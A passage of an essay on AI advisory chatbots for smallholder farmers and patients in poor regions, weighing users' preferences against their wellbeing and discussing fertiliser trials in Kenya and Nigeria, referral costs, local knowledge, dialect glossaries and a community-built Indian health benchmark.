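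An objective idea of wellbeing avoids some of this guesswork. Gabriel's list includes health, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and self-worth, and he thinks people disagree about these less than about many other moral questions. The list helps when someone would knowingly choose what is bad for him, as when the labourer works through a fever because he needs the wage. But it doesn't settle what to tell him, because rest is good for him and so is being able to feed his children. An adviser that manoeuvred him into resting would also be taking away his autonomy to protect his health.

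For most questions about crops and minor illness, informed preference seems the best target, because only the user knows what she would have to give up to follow the advice. It is a poor target when the patient is an infant, or when the delay from a long explanation could be fatal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes instead holding each AI system to the norms of its social role. A health chatbot would then be held to roughly the same duties to patients as a good nurse. This gives builders a familiar model, but a good nurse also has to choose among the same five answers.

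### Informing a preference or changing it

Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, put cases like the labourer's to 200 adults on a campus in Bangalore. The first hundred read pairs of chats about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. In each pair, one bot followed clinical guidelines and the other prescribed an antibiotic, an antidiarrhoeal drug or an injection, as Indian patients have come to expect. Asked which advice they would accept, 54 people chose the over-prescribing bot at least two times out of three. That is too close to an even split to count as a majority, though the researchers treat it as one in their abstract. Among people who had not gone beyond school, 72% preferred the over-prescribing bot, compared with 36% of graduates. One participant asked why anyone would take time off work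 to see a doctor who only said to go home and rest.

The other hundred compared the over-prescribing bot with one that gave the guideline advice plus a short explanation, for instance that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. This time 85% preferred the guideline advice. If the explanation informed people, a sentence or so was enough to move many of them from a present preference for antibiotics to an informed preference against them.

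The explanation may not have informed all of the participants. One said that the bot's reasons could be cross-checked. Another liked the explanation because it showed that the bot was educated, and might have liked a false one just as much. Raghunath and colleagues could have tested this by giving the over-prescribing bot an equally fluent explanation, but they did not. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that people form preferences partly through their dealings with a system. Counting satisfied users therefore can't show whether a system respects them or wins their compliance by changing what they want. In Andhra Pradesh, a sentence about healthy soil might move farmers towards the chief minister's target as easily whether or not it helped them decide.

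### The official fertiliser dose in Kenya

Kenya's agriculture ministry recommends hybrid seed and fertiliser for maize because together they raised yields by 40% to 100% on experimental farms. In *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?* (2008), Duflo, Kremer and Robinson tested whether the seed and fertiliser were profitable on ordinary farms. They picked farmers at random from lists of school parents in Busia, a fairly poor district in western Kenya, and ran six trials over three years, starting in July 2000.

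A field officer from the non-profit International Child Support measured out three small adjacent plots on each farm. In the early trials, the farmer grew traditional maize without fertiliser on one plot. Another plot got a top dressing of calcium ammonium nitrate, a nitrogen fertiliser, when the maize was knee-high. The third got the ministry's full package of hybrid seed, a phosphate fertiliser at planting and the nitrogen top dressing later. Several trials also compared a quarter, a half and a whole teaspoon of top dressing per planting hole, the whole teaspoon being the official dose. The non-profit paid for the seed and fertiliser, and its staff helped apply them and weighed the harvest.

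The researchers then calculated each farmer's rate of return over the season:

$$r = 100 \times \frac{\text{value of the extra maize} - \text{cost of the inputs}}{\text{cost of the inputs}}$$

| Treatment | Plots | Mean rise in yield | Mean return | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon | 112 | 28% | 5% | −28% |
| ½ teaspoon | 202 | 48% | 36% | 24% |
| 1 teaspoon | 274 | 63% | −11% | −17% |
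| Full official package | 85 | 91% | −39% | −49% |

The package produced the most maize but lost the most money. The average farmer got back about 61 shillings' worth of maize for every 100 shillings spent on it. Half a teaspoon, used on an average holding of just under an acre, would have added about 1,100 shillings, more than a month's farm wages, to a maize crop worth 8,000.

Only the gain from half a teaspoon and the loss on the package are statistically clear. The loss on a whole teaspoon could be due to chance, and the quarter-teaspoon result is too noisy to mean much. The method probably overstates the gains from fertiliser, because Duflo and colleagues valued the maize at its price just before the next harvest, when it is scarce. That was reasonable, since most of these farmers run out of maize and have to buy it, but anyone who sold straight after harvest would have earned less.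 The package may still be profitable for farmers who can afford the other things it needs to work well. Prices and seed have also changed in the twenty years since.

These results don't show that poor farmers who avoid fertiliser are right to do so. Only 37% of the farmers had ever used it, although a modest dose would have been profitable for most of them. Timing was part of the problem. In related work, the researchers offered fertiliser at full price with free delivery just after harvest, when farmers had cash, and the share using it rose by at least a third. Free delivery later in the season, when the crop needed the fertiliser, made no difference. An adviser that waits for a farmer to ask about top dressing may therefore recommend the right dose after she has spent her harvest money.

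More recent research suggests that no single national fertiliser dose can be right. *Profitability of climate smart soil fertility investment across Sub Saharan Africa* (2022), from the International Food Policy Research Institute, counts fertiliser as profitable only if it earns a return of at least 30% in at least 70% of years. By that standard, fertiliser was not reliably profitable in roughly a quarter of the area it modelled. *One Size Fits All?*, a randomised trial in Nigeria, found that personalised advice on fertilising rice raised yields by 7% and profits by 10%.

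### An invented acre of maize

The Kenyan averages don't show what a bad season does to one household. Suppose, for illustration, that a farmer has one acre, 5,000 shillings in savings and a choice of three plans. Maize sells for 30 shillings a kilo. Three seasons in ten are bad. If she needs more cash than she has, she can borrow the difference until harvest at 10% interest. Her household needs 10,000 shillings, in cash or maize, to last until the following harvest. If she has less, she has to sell her cow.

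| | No fertiliser | Half dose | Recommended package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of inputs | 0 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Loan and interest to repay | 0 | 0 | 7,700 |
| Harvest in a good season | 700 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,300 kg |
| Harvest in a bad season | 400 kg | 450 kg | 450 kg |
| Average harvest | 610 kg | 835 kg | 1,045 kg |
| What she has after a good season | 26,000 | 31,000 | 31,300 |
| What she has after a bad season | 17,000 | 14,500 | 5,800 |
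| Average of what she has | 23,300 | 26,050 | 23,650 |
| Chance of selling the cow | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The average harvest is 0.7 times the good one plus 0.3 times the bad one. For the package, that is 0.7 × 1,300 + 0.3 × 450 = 1,045 kilos, worth 31,350 shillings. After adding her savings of 5,000 and subtracting 12,000 for inputs and 700 in interest, she has 23,650 shillings left.

The package produces a much higher yield, and in a good season it leaves her 300 shillings better off than the half dose would. In a bad season it leaves her 8,700 shillings worse off than the half dose, and she loses the cow. The two would break even on average if bad seasons came only once in 30 years. The package would also come out ahead on average if maize sold for more than about 41 shillings a kilo.

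A ministry responsible for the district's grain supply has reason to focus on the average harvest, and an adviser built on its documents will probably recommend the package. The farmer, however, has to live with the result of whichever season she gets. Even the half dose leaves her with less after a bad season than using no fertiliser, so a cautious farmer could reasonably refuse it. An adviser can lay out the figures, but it can't use data about her soil to work out how much she minds the risk.

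Duflo and colleagues found less risk than this in real half-teaspoon plots. Income after costs varied only slightly more with fertiliser than without it, and they doubted that fear of risk explained why farmers didn't use it. The risk in the invented case comes mostly from the size of the package and the loan. Both matter to an adviser because many farmers can't pay for what it recommends, as later sections show. According to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*, people who review FarmerChat's answers in India and Kenya consider whether farmers can afford to follow the advice, buy the inputs locally and find the labour.

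### Telling farmers how much returns vary

An adviser could give a farmer the spread of likely returns as well as the average. In a trial in northern Nigeria, this encouraged farmers to use fertiliser, although a ministry might worry that it would frighten them away. *Digital Extension, Price Risk, and Farm Performance*, by Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues, describes how 99 villages, with 792 households, were randomly assigned to three kinds of advice, given before planting in 2017 and again in 2018. Some farmers heard only the standard regional dose. Others got a dose for their own field, worked out by an extension officer with a tablet, and an expected return based on the current maize price. The rest got all of that plus low, middling and high prices from past seasons. The prices given in 2017 were 6,625, 8,086 and 10,569 naira for a 100-kilo bag.

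After two years, the farmers who had seen the range of prices used about 15 kilos more nutrients per hectare than those with the standard advice. Their yields were 0.37 tonnes per hectare higher, and their net revenue was 14% higher, or about $69 per hectare. The farmers given a single expected return harvested 0.19 tonnes more per hectare, with no clear rise in fertiliser use or net revenue. VoxDev's *Customised information improves agricultural extension uptake in Nigeria* (2022) suggests that admitting the uncertainty may have made the advice more credible. The advice may also have been better, because the price range came from years of post-harvest records, while the single figure was the price of maize before planting. The trial covered only prices, so farmers heard nothing about how often the rains might fail.

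Only households in the richer half of the sample clearly increased their fertiliser use. This fits the example of the invented acre, where knowing the odds doesn't help a farmer pay for fertiliser.

Two of the same researchers, Chamberlin and Oyinbo, are now testing the idea with a chatbot. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, registered a trial with 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 northern Nigerian villages. Every household can use the chatbot in the local language through Telegram, a messaging app. The researchers divided the villages into four equal groups:

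- In the comparison group, the chatbot recommends a fertiliser package and gives single estimates of what it will earn.
- In another group, it also explains how harvests and prices vary, sets out several scenarios and adjusts its advice for risk.
- A third group gets the same risk-aware chatbot and a short video about risk and how to ask the chatbot about it.
- The last group gets the risk-aware chatbot and a game in which farmers invest in fertiliser, see what chance brings and win real rewards.

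The game and the video are meant to help because a farmer who has never thought in probabilities may not know to ask for them. The researchers will measure fertiliser spending, yield, gross margin, trust and farmers' sense of control over their decisions. They registered the trial on 15 June 2026, the last day of the planned intervention but well before harvest. It runs until December 2027 and has no published results yet. Because every group has a chatbot, the trial can't show whether a chatbot is better than none. Its results could also mislead if the season is good, because farmers who heeded the warnings would look as if they had wasted money.

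### What it costs to go to hospital

Following health advice also costs money, even where treatment is free. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a 2026 study of OpenAI's consumer health service, compares two mistakes a chatbot can make about urgency. Understating it may lead to a death, while overstating it "primarily increases healthcare utilization". That phrase describes the second mistake from a hospital manager's point of view, but for a poor patient who lives far from town, an unnecessary visit mostly uses up her own money and time.

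Lesotho offers free cervical cancer screening, yet a visit costs the average patient $21.40, according to *A patient costing analysis of Lesotho’s cervical cancer screening program*. Less than a dollar of that goes to medical expenses. Transport accounts for $10.30, and nearly all the rest is time and lost income, including the time of relatives who come along.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a widow with three small children earns $4 a day. She messages a health adviser about a pain, and it tells her to go to the district hospital. The trip costs her $19: $6 for the return fare, $1 for food, $8 in lost wages for two days, and $4 for a neighbour to mind the children. If one trip in four ends with no doctor available and she has to come back, seeing a doctor costs her an average of $19 / 0.75, or about $25, which is more than six days' earnings. Waiting for the nurse who visits her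 village on Thursday would cost her half a day's pay.

If the pain could be a sign of something that kills within days, she should go to the hospital even if she has to borrow money. The adviser should tell her that plainly, then help her find the fare. If waiting until Thursday adds almost no risk, going now would deprive her children of a week's food for very little medical benefit. A chatbot can't examine her, and an operator who fears blame for a missed emergency has a strong incentive to make it send her to the hospital in both cases.

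Families already make this kind of judgement for themselves. Nanyonjo, Bagorogoza and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the cost of referral and willingness to pay for referral*, followed up 203 sick children in Uganda whom community health workers had referred to a health centre or hospital. Fewer than half went. The odds of going were almost three times as high for children with danger signs such as convulsions. Carers who went bore about 70% of the total cost, some $5 in cash and lost time, or roughly a day's household income. Among those who stayed at home, 28% said the child had got better, 25% that the facility was closed and 21% that it was too far.

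Many seriously ill children don't reach the facility they are referred to. *Effectiveness of rectal artesunate as pre-referral treatment for severe malaria in children* reports that 65% of its patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo completed the journey, 57% in Uganda and 41% in Nigeria. But *Compliance With Referral Advice After Treatment With Prereferral Rectal Artesunate* found that nearly all families in another three-country study followed the advice, probably because the health workers were thoroughly trained. Parents who did not go mostly blamed the cost.

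### Several people and one phone

Gabriel's distinctions are mainly about one person and one AI system. In a village, several people may depend on the answer one of them gets, and the person who types the question may not be the one who pays, does the work or is ill.

Suppose a husband asks how to get more maize, and the adviser recommends an extra round of weeding. He sells the crop, and his wife does the weeding. Whether the advice looks profitable depends on what the adviser assumes her time is worth. If it assumes zero, it treats her extra days in the field as free. Oyinbo and colleagues valued family labour at the local daily wage in their main results, and at zero in a check.

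Medical care for one child can also conflict with the needs of the rest of the family. In Bangladesh, *Community perception and utilization of services for the severe wasted children* found that mothers and other carers were reluctant to stay in hospital with a severely malnourished child because they had housework to do and nobody to mind the other children, and some husbands would not allow it. *Caregivers’ health-seeking behaviour for children participating in an integrated school health programme* describes a South African grandmother, ill herself, with eight children to look after. Telling her again to take one of them to the clinic would serve that child but go against her interests and perhaps those of the other children. An adviser might serve them all by asking who else could take the child.

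Some conflicts are much harder, such as when a parent opposes treatment for a newborn. *Referral systems for preterm, low birth weight, and sick newborns in Ethiopia* includes accounts of rural families who let sick newborns die at home because they did not yet see the babies as full members of the household. It also reports that families feared the cost of transport and drugs. A newborn makes no requests and has no preferences about hospitals, informed or otherwise, so wellbeing is the only one of the five standards that can apply to her. The adviser therefore has to press for treatment even when the parent using it objects.

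Health workers may also be tempted to use an AI voice to overrule relatives in easier cases. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) reports that two of 20 community health workers in rural India, after being shown a training chatbot that plays a patient, proposed playing its voice to family members who resisted their advice. This pressure may be justified when a husband is blocking his wife's care, but a relative who resists may know, when the health worker doesn't, that the family has no money for the bus.

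### Wants that have shrunk to fit hardship

A woman who says she doesn't need a hospital may mean that she isn't very ill, that she can't afford it, or that she has learned to expect little. Philosophers use the term adaptive preference for a want that hardship has reduced. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with little opportunity or hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people from luckier backgrounds. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Sen rejects happiness and satisfied desires as measures of wellbeing, since a hungry, sick person who expects very little can score well on both. User ratings have the same weakness, because a farmer who has never had useful advice from the government may give full marks to a mediocre chatbot.

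Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and proposes using a list of central human capabilities instead. The difficulty is who decides which preferences to set aside. Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, agrees that people sometimes content themselves with their own deprivation, but warns against treating this as a lack of autonomy, because doing so makes it easier to discount what they say about their own lives. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her earlier book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, adds that saying people lack autonomy places the fault in their attitudes, although deprivation produced those attitudes.

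A planner could misuse the idea to dismiss almost any refusal. If a farmer turns down natural farming because output falls for the first couple of years, the planner might say that poverty has taught her to expect too little, when she may depend on that output for food.

The evidence on hospital referrals suggests that lack of money explains more refusals than lowered hopes do. The Ugandan carers told Nanyonjo and colleagues that they would pay $8.25 on average to follow a referral, several times what they actually spent. People tend to overstate such sums, and a few large answers probably pulled up the average, but the answers still indicate that the carers wanted treatment. In Malawi, *An Intervention to Improve Uptake of Referrals for Children with Ear Disease* found that none of the carers could afford the trip to the hospital alone, so they collected money from relatives and friends.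 One telephoned family in Johannesburg, but they had not been paid either.

An adviser can ask the woman whether she would go to the hospital if someone paid the fare and minded the children. Her answer will often show whether she can't get there or doesn't want to go. If she would go, she needs to hear about transport schemes or a nearer clinic. If she still says no, the adviser can tell her what treatment could do for her and ask what happened the last time she went. She may have given up on hospitals in general, or she may know something about this one that isn't in the ministry's documents.

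## What local knowledge is, and when an adviser should rely on it

Suppose the woman says she won't go back to the hospital because her sister spent a night in labour there and nobody came. The ministry's list of facilities describes it as open day and night, with a trained midwife. An adviser could treat her remark as a fear to calm, or as a more recent report on the hospital than the list. The remark is local knowledge, meaning what people in a place know from practice about its soils, pests, illnesses, words, prices and customs. But her mother may tell her just as confidently that cow dung helps a newborn's navel to heal, a common belief that can give the baby tetanus if she acts on it.

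### Five kinds of local knowledge

An outsider would have to check different kinds of local knowledge in different ways.

| Kind | In farming | In health | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about a place | Which corner of a field floods | Which clinic has no nurse at night | Go and look, or ask several people |
| Practical skill | Telling by touch when soil is ready to plough | Seeing at a glance that a baby is very ill | Compare the person's judgements with measurements |
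| Vocabulary | A village's name for a pest | A dialect word for fever | Ask people who speak the dialect |
| Social knowledge | Whose turn it is to take water from the canal | Whose permission a young wife needs to travel | Ask people separately and in private |
| Beliefs about causes and cures | Ash kills armyworm | Papaya leaves cure dengue | Compare many cases with and without the remedy |

A single remark can combine several kinds of local knowledge. Suppose a farmer says her low field is sour and needs ash after a flood. She is using a local word, reporting that the field floods and proposing a cure. An adviser should accept the word, because it means whatever people there use it to mean. It should normally accept the report of flooding too, because she has seen the field and no official has. It can still check the cure, which is sound in this case because wood ash makes acid soil less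 acidic.

### Scott's case for practical knowledge

Practical skill is the hardest kind of local knowledge to write down. In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott (1998) calls it mētis, a Greek word for the cunning that people acquire through repeated practice in changing conditions. He retells a story from medical schools about a doctor who was unusually good at spotting early syphilis but couldn't say how. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for weeks before they all realised that he was reacting to a slight tremor of the eyes. Until then, nobody could have found the sign in a textbook or through a search.

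Some practical knowledge can be stated in a sentence. According to legend, Native Americans told the first colonists in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac might instead give a date, such as 20 May, which would be wrong for the hills, the coast or the far north of the region. Its publisher would also choose a late date, because readers would blame the almanac more for a crop killed by frost than for a few lost days of growth. The oak-leaf rule adjusts to each valley and each spring. Scott adds that the planters probably watched several signs at once and waited if the signs conflicted.

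Scott's best farming example comes from a Malaysian village where he did fieldwork. Large red ants were ruining the fruit on a prized mango tree. An elderly neighbour, Mat Isa, knew that small black ants fight red ones and lay their eggs in the curled dead leaves of the nipah palm. Over several weeks he collected leaves full of eggs and set them against the trunk. The eggs hatched, the black ants won a week-long battle, and the crop survived. Scott doubts that any extension officer would have known about this or thought to ask.

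Scott argues from such cases that general rules work only when someone with local experience adapts them, and that officials who suppress this experience usually wreck their own schemes. He also thinks poor farmers have strong reasons to observe carefully, because their livelihoods depend on the results. He points out that an extension agent "does not have to take her own advice". The same is true of a chatbot and the people who choose its documents.

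The main criticism is that Scott romanticises tradition. In a 1999 review in the London Review of Books, Paul Seabright accuses him of telling the stories people like to hear, in which the peasant beats the professor. Seabright's counterexample is a vineyard in southern France, planted by a couple with no winemaking experience on the advice of two academics. Critics soon compared its wine with the best of Bordeaux. His more serious example is childbirth. Folk wisdom in many poor countries allows people to cut the umbilical cord with a dirty, rusting sickle, and Seabright credits the fall in infant deaths almost entirely to modern hygiene and public health replacing such customs. He also complains that Scott slides between the truism that every grand plan disappoints someone and the much stronger claim that such plans do more harm than good.

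Scott concedes much of this. He writes that he isn't defending traditional medicine against modern research, and that Mat Isa would have bought a cheap pesticide if the local shop had sold one. Seabright replies that Scott makes these concessions and then argues as before. Neither counts how often local practice is right, and an adviser can't tell from a list of successes or failures whether to believe the next farmer.

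### Why experience teaches some things better than others

People learn more reliably from experience when the results are quick and obvious. Mat Isa could see within a week whether the black ants had won, and he was risking only the fruit of one tree. Variolation, another of Scott's examples, was an early form of inoculation that gave people a mild case of smallpox. It killed between 1% and 3% of the people inoculated, while epidemics killed one or two people in six. People could notice a difference that large without statistics, and by the sixteenth century people in India, China, the Middle East and Europe were using the method without knowing why it worked.

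By contrast, an honest and observant birth attendant might never suspect that putting dung on the cord kills newborns. Suppose, for illustration, that it kills two in every hundred through tetanus, and that four in every hundred die of something else. An attendant who delivers 20 babies a year would see about six deaths in five years if families used dung and four if they didn't, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. A ministry that compared 100,000 births with dung and 100,000 without would find about 6,000 deaths in the first group and 4,000 in the second.

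Official evidence is therefore likely to be better than village experience on harms that are rare, slow or scattered. It is usually worse on what happens in one field in one season. The official fertiliser package, for example, lost the Kenyan farmers money. To judge a claim, an adviser needs to ask how soon the people making it would have found out if they were wrong. It does not need to decide whether it trusts villagers in general.

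### Whose knowledge counts

Some scholars have argued that officials often ignore rural people's knowledge for reasons unrelated to its quality. In 1979 the British development scholar Robert Chambers edited a journal issue called *Rural Development: Whose Knowledge Counts?* One of its articles, Swift's *Notes on Traditional Knowledge, Modern Knowledge and Rural Development*, describes modern knowledge as an instrument of power that belongs to the technician. Swift argues that when a project stresses the government agent's knowledge, it devalues villagers' knowledge and denies that they can invent anything. Chambers developed the point in his later work *Whose Reality Counts?*, which traces many past errors in development to domination by people with power and recommends methods that let villagers analyse their own situation.

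*Scientist or Resource-Poor Farmer*, a paper in the archive of Chambers's work, calls farmers the relevant experts and ends by asking whose knowledge counts, who chooses and who gains. A ministry could do well on the first question by filling a chatbot with farmers' tips, but badly on the other two by deciding alone which tips to keep and using them to promote the crops it already wanted. Another article from the 1979 issue, *The Exploitation of Indigenous Knowledge or the Indigenous Exploitation of Knowledge*, treats rural people's influence over technical change as the main issue and the supply of useful tips as a lesser one.

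Howes and Chambers (1979), in *Indigenous Technical Knowledge*, distinguish between a stock of knowledge and the process by which people create it and pass it on. The builders of an advisory chatbot can copy the stock into a knowledge base, but not the process, in which farmers might, for example, try a new seed in the corner of a field and argue about the result. If farmers asked the chatbot and stopped asking each other, the copy would slowly go out of date because nobody would be producing the knowledge needed to update it.

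Critics of this tradition usually say that it treats rural people as a single group with a single body of knowledge. The anthropologist David Mosse, who worked on a farming project in western India, argued in 1994 that public sessions meant to bring out villagers' views tended to present the interests of leading men as everyone's. Women often couldn't attend or didn't speak. An official who consults a village as a single group may hear only the views of its most powerful families.

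In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker says testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice about a speaker, rather than an honest mistake, leads a hearer to believe her less than she deserves. Her best-known example is from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where an Alabama jury disbelieves Tom Robinson's good evidence because he is Black. Fricker also describes people who suffer this injustice before they speak, because nobody thinks their opinion is worth asking for. Scott's extension officers, who would never have asked about ants, may have treated Mat Isa this way.

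Builders can give software a rule that works like a prejudice, even though the software may have none itself. Suppose a farmer reports that the recommended spray has stopped killing her caterpillars. She may be right, because pests do develop resistance. But if the operator has told the model to treat any conflict with the documents as the user's error, it will repeat the recommended dose and suggest that she measured it badly. One way to check for this is to send the same report under an agronomist's name. If the system passes the agronomist's report to an expert but not hers, the builders have discounted her report because of who she is.

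Fricker's main remedy is for hearers to notice their own prejudice and correct for it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected in 2012 that individual virtue is too weak a remedy when the injustice comes from how institutions work, and that institutions need their own remedies. Her objection applies especially to chatbots, because no person is listening when a user speaks. Fricker also asks hearers to give a speaker as much credibility as her evidence supports, and no more. A mother whom nurses have always ignored deserves belief when she says she is in pain, but she can still be wrong about the effects of cow dung.

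### Words, evidence and authority

Local knowledge can have three roles in an adviser. It can supply words that the system must understand to answer the question. It can be evidence, which the adviser weighs against documents and measurements. Or it can be the authority that settles the answer. The table applies each role to a sound practice that official guidance omits, a harmful remedy and an outdated planting calendar.

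| | Words only | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black ants to protect a mango tree | Identifies the ants from their local name, then recommends an insecticide | Says that neighbours have done this successfully at no cost, and suggests trying it on one tree | Tells every grower with red ants to do the same |
| Cow dung on a newborn's cord | Recognises the local name for the dressing and gives standard advice on cord care | Warns against dung, and asks whether anyone has already used it and whether the baby is feeding | Recommends dung |
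| Sowing when a certain tree flowers | Recognises the name of the season and gives the official date | Compares the tree's recent record with the forecast | Tells the farmer to sow when the tree flowers |

An adviser does best to treat all three as evidence, though for different reasons. Mat Isa's method worked on his tree, but growers in Vietnam and parts of West Africa encourage red weaver ants in their orchards because the ants eat pests. A chatbot that promoted the method everywhere could deprive some growers of their best protection. Treating the method as evidence means telling growers about it, where it worked, and how to try it cheaply.

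The belief about dung is false, but the adviser still benefits from knowing about it. If families in the district use dung, this baby may already have it on the umbilical stump. A newborn who fed well for a few days, then stops sucking and goes stiff, may have tetanus and needs a hospital at once. An adviser that only corrected the belief would miss this danger. It should also suggest an alternative, such as keeping the stump clean and dry, because the grandmother wants to protect the baby and is unlikely to accept doing nothing.

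A planting calendar that worked for decades can become unreliable. Imagine a village that sows millet when a certain tree flowers, because the rains usually follow within two weeks. Suppose they did so in 27 of the 30 years up to 2010, but in only six of the 15 years since, or 40%. The rule still worked in 73% of all 45 years, so older farmers who remember them have good reason to trust it. But a farmer who sows and then waits a month for rain may lose her seed. A decent forecast of when the rains will start, like those India sent by text message in 2025, would serve her better.

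Climate change can make official sowing dates unreliable as well as local calendars, because the agriculture department may have worked out its date from the same 30 years. Some local rules should cope with warming better than any fixed date. Oak leaves and maize both respond to warmth, so an early spring brings both forward, but a tree that flowers in response to heat may be a poor guide to rains that depend on distant oceans. Villagers may also have changed the rule already. Scott describes explorers in nineteenth-century West Africa who met people growing maize, a crop from the Americas, and found that they had developed elaborate rituals and myths about it after perhaps two generations. An adviser could ask the farmer when she last sowed by the tree and what happened.

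An adviser should defer to some kinds of local knowledge. If three people in a village say that the bridge is down, the adviser should not send a patient over it, even if a map shows a road. Local speakers should also decide what a word means. On social matters, the adviser should normally defer to the user, who knows whether asking her mother-in-law for the fare would cause trouble. It should almost never defer to beliefs about causes and cures, and it should be just as cautious about a ministry's beliefs when nobody has tested them on ordinary farms.

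### Glossaries and standard Tamil

All of this depends on the system recognising farmers' words correctly. Dennison and colleagues report that names of crops, pests and diseases, along with units and numbers, make up about a fifth of the vocabulary farmers use with FarmerChat. A single error can change the question, as when the software transcribes masoor, the Hindi word for red lentils, as "mushroom". The team therefore tests each new speech recogniser on recordings of its own users, some made in noisy fields, and penalises mistakes in farming terms.

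In Bihar many farmers speak Bhojpuri, which language models handle much less well than Hindi. FarmerChat's team worked with local people on a glossary of Bhojpuri words that farmers commonly use in place of Hindi ones, and the system replaces these with the Hindi words before it does anything else. This method is far cheaper than training a Bhojpuri model, and it works because the two languages are similar and many people speak both. It can't help with a word that has no Hindi equivalent.

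VetBot, the chatbot for livestock owners, had less money. Its field staff reported that farmers in Tamil Nadu used several dialect words for fever that the system didn't recognise. The developers added these words to the prompt, but new cases kept coming in, and they eventually asked users to communicate in "standard Tamil". That shifted the work of translation from the developers to the farmers, and people with little schooling will find it hardest. Standard words also caused errors. VetBot returned treatments for goats when asked about lambs, because the Tamil term for a lamb, *semmari aadu*, contains the word for a goat, *aadu*.

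Vocabulary also differs between neighbours. Women using FarmerChat often describe farm machinery in everyday words where men use technical terms, and older farmers use traditional names. A glossary compiled from the speech of young men would serve older women worst. AI support for some languages has far bigger gaps. In mid-2025 most models didn't support Oromo, one of the main languages of Ethiopia. Models could write Kikuyu, but no software could transcribe spoken Kikuyu. Newer models have probably closed some of these gaps, but a word that only a few villages use will rarely appear in training data.

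### Farmers' videos and regional groups

FarmerChat uses local knowledge as evidence mainly through the thousands of videos that farmers have made with Digital Green since 2008. Transcripts of the videos go into its knowledge base, except where a state restricts the service to the state's own documents. Because the search works in English, software first translates each transcript and people check the translation. This process preserves what the farmer said fairly well but omits what she showed with her hands, so the practical skill that made video a good medium is most likely to be lost.

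Videos also used to give farmers something to watch and discuss together. In *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, High, Singh and Nemes (2025) studied FarmerChat in four countries and found that it made advice more accessible and more personal, but still leaned towards one-way communication with individuals. They recommend building it into groups that farmers already trust and giving farmers ways to respond. In Howes and Chambers' terms, FarmerChat has drawn on the stock of farmers' knowledge but done less to support the process.

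When ASHABot, the service for Indian health workers, has no answer in its knowledge base, it forwards the question to several experienced local staff on WhatsApp, and a language model combines their replies. The question goes to several people because none of them is a doctor and each may have gaps in their knowledge. The design is sensible, but the staff have other work, and their replies often arrived after the health worker had looked elsewhere or the patient had gone without an answer.

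No builder can collect separate knowledge for every village. P14, the agricultural expert who described FarmerChat's arrangement in Andhra Pradesh, thinks adapting a large service to very local words and explanations is "almost impossible", at least for now. Builders usually compromise by grouping places into regions. CataractBot, for instance, retrieves advice on what to eat after eye surgery based on the food of the patient's region. Shiksha Copilot, a lesson-planning tool for Indian teachers, divides the state of Karnataka into north, south and coast, puts examples from several regions into each plan and lets the teacher choose.

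That last step would be harder to copy in an adviser for the public. A teacher knows which example suits her class, but a farmer choosing between three regional pest treatments may not know which region's conditions match her own. The regional boundaries would also have to change with the question, because dialect, soil and rainfall seldom follow the same lines. A hillside farm may have more in common with another hillside farm 100 kilometres away than with one in the valley below.

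### Advice for one person or for the village

Most chatbots answer one person at a time, while farmers have usually learned by watching each other's fields and arguing about them. The International Food Policy Research Institute discussed this problem on 7 April 2025 with 20 members of a consortium that works on AI advice for small farmers. In *Asking the right questions*, Jones-Garcia, Davis and Singaraju report the conclusions and warn against what they call a deficit-based assumption, that farmers lack knowledge and that outsiders can fix this by sending the right content.

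The group proposed that advisers label each recommendation as personal, household or community in scope, and prompt users to consult neighbours or an extension agent before acting. This makes good sense for a pest that spreads between fields, such as armyworm, because a farmer who sprays alone may waste her money, and her neighbours may know whether the spray worked last year. The prompt would be less useful where the neighbours know no more than she does, or where the pest would eat the crop before the agent arrived.

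The same prompt could harm patients. One sample question in an Indian study of health chatbots comes from someone whose gynaecologist "tells my mother everything". Telling her to discuss it with her family would defeat her purpose in asking a machine. A label for scope would help here too, if builders used it to decide when the chatbot should not suggest consulting anyone.

The group also discussed how local networks can exclude people, especially women, and spread false information. Its proposed safeguards include choosing a project's overseers openly and rotating them, offering alternatives for people who are offline, and giving users a clear way to complain. These proposals are the opinions of experienced practitioners, and nobody has yet tested them against each other. The participants came from research centres, Digital Green, the Gates Foundation and similar bodies, and the published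 account doesn't mention any farmers among them.

### A health benchmark from three language communities

The gynaecologist question comes from an attempt to let communities decide what makes a health chatbot good. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. In medicine, these questions often come from exams and are sometimes translated from English. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) instead built a benchmark from questions asked by Indian chatbot users. They carried out their method, Samiksha, in three steps between June and August 2025.

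1. *Choosing the topics.* The researchers interviewed five Indian health organisations, most of which had already run chatbots, about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. From this they drew eight topics, such as maternal health and care of the elderly, and a ninth for everything else.
2. *Writing the questions.* Fifteen paid workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, wrote 810 questions in their own languages from their own lives and concerns.
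3. *Judging the answers.* Three language models answered every question. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and apparent accuracy. They also chose between pairs of answers, and explained their choices in voice notes. Two language models did the same job for comparison.

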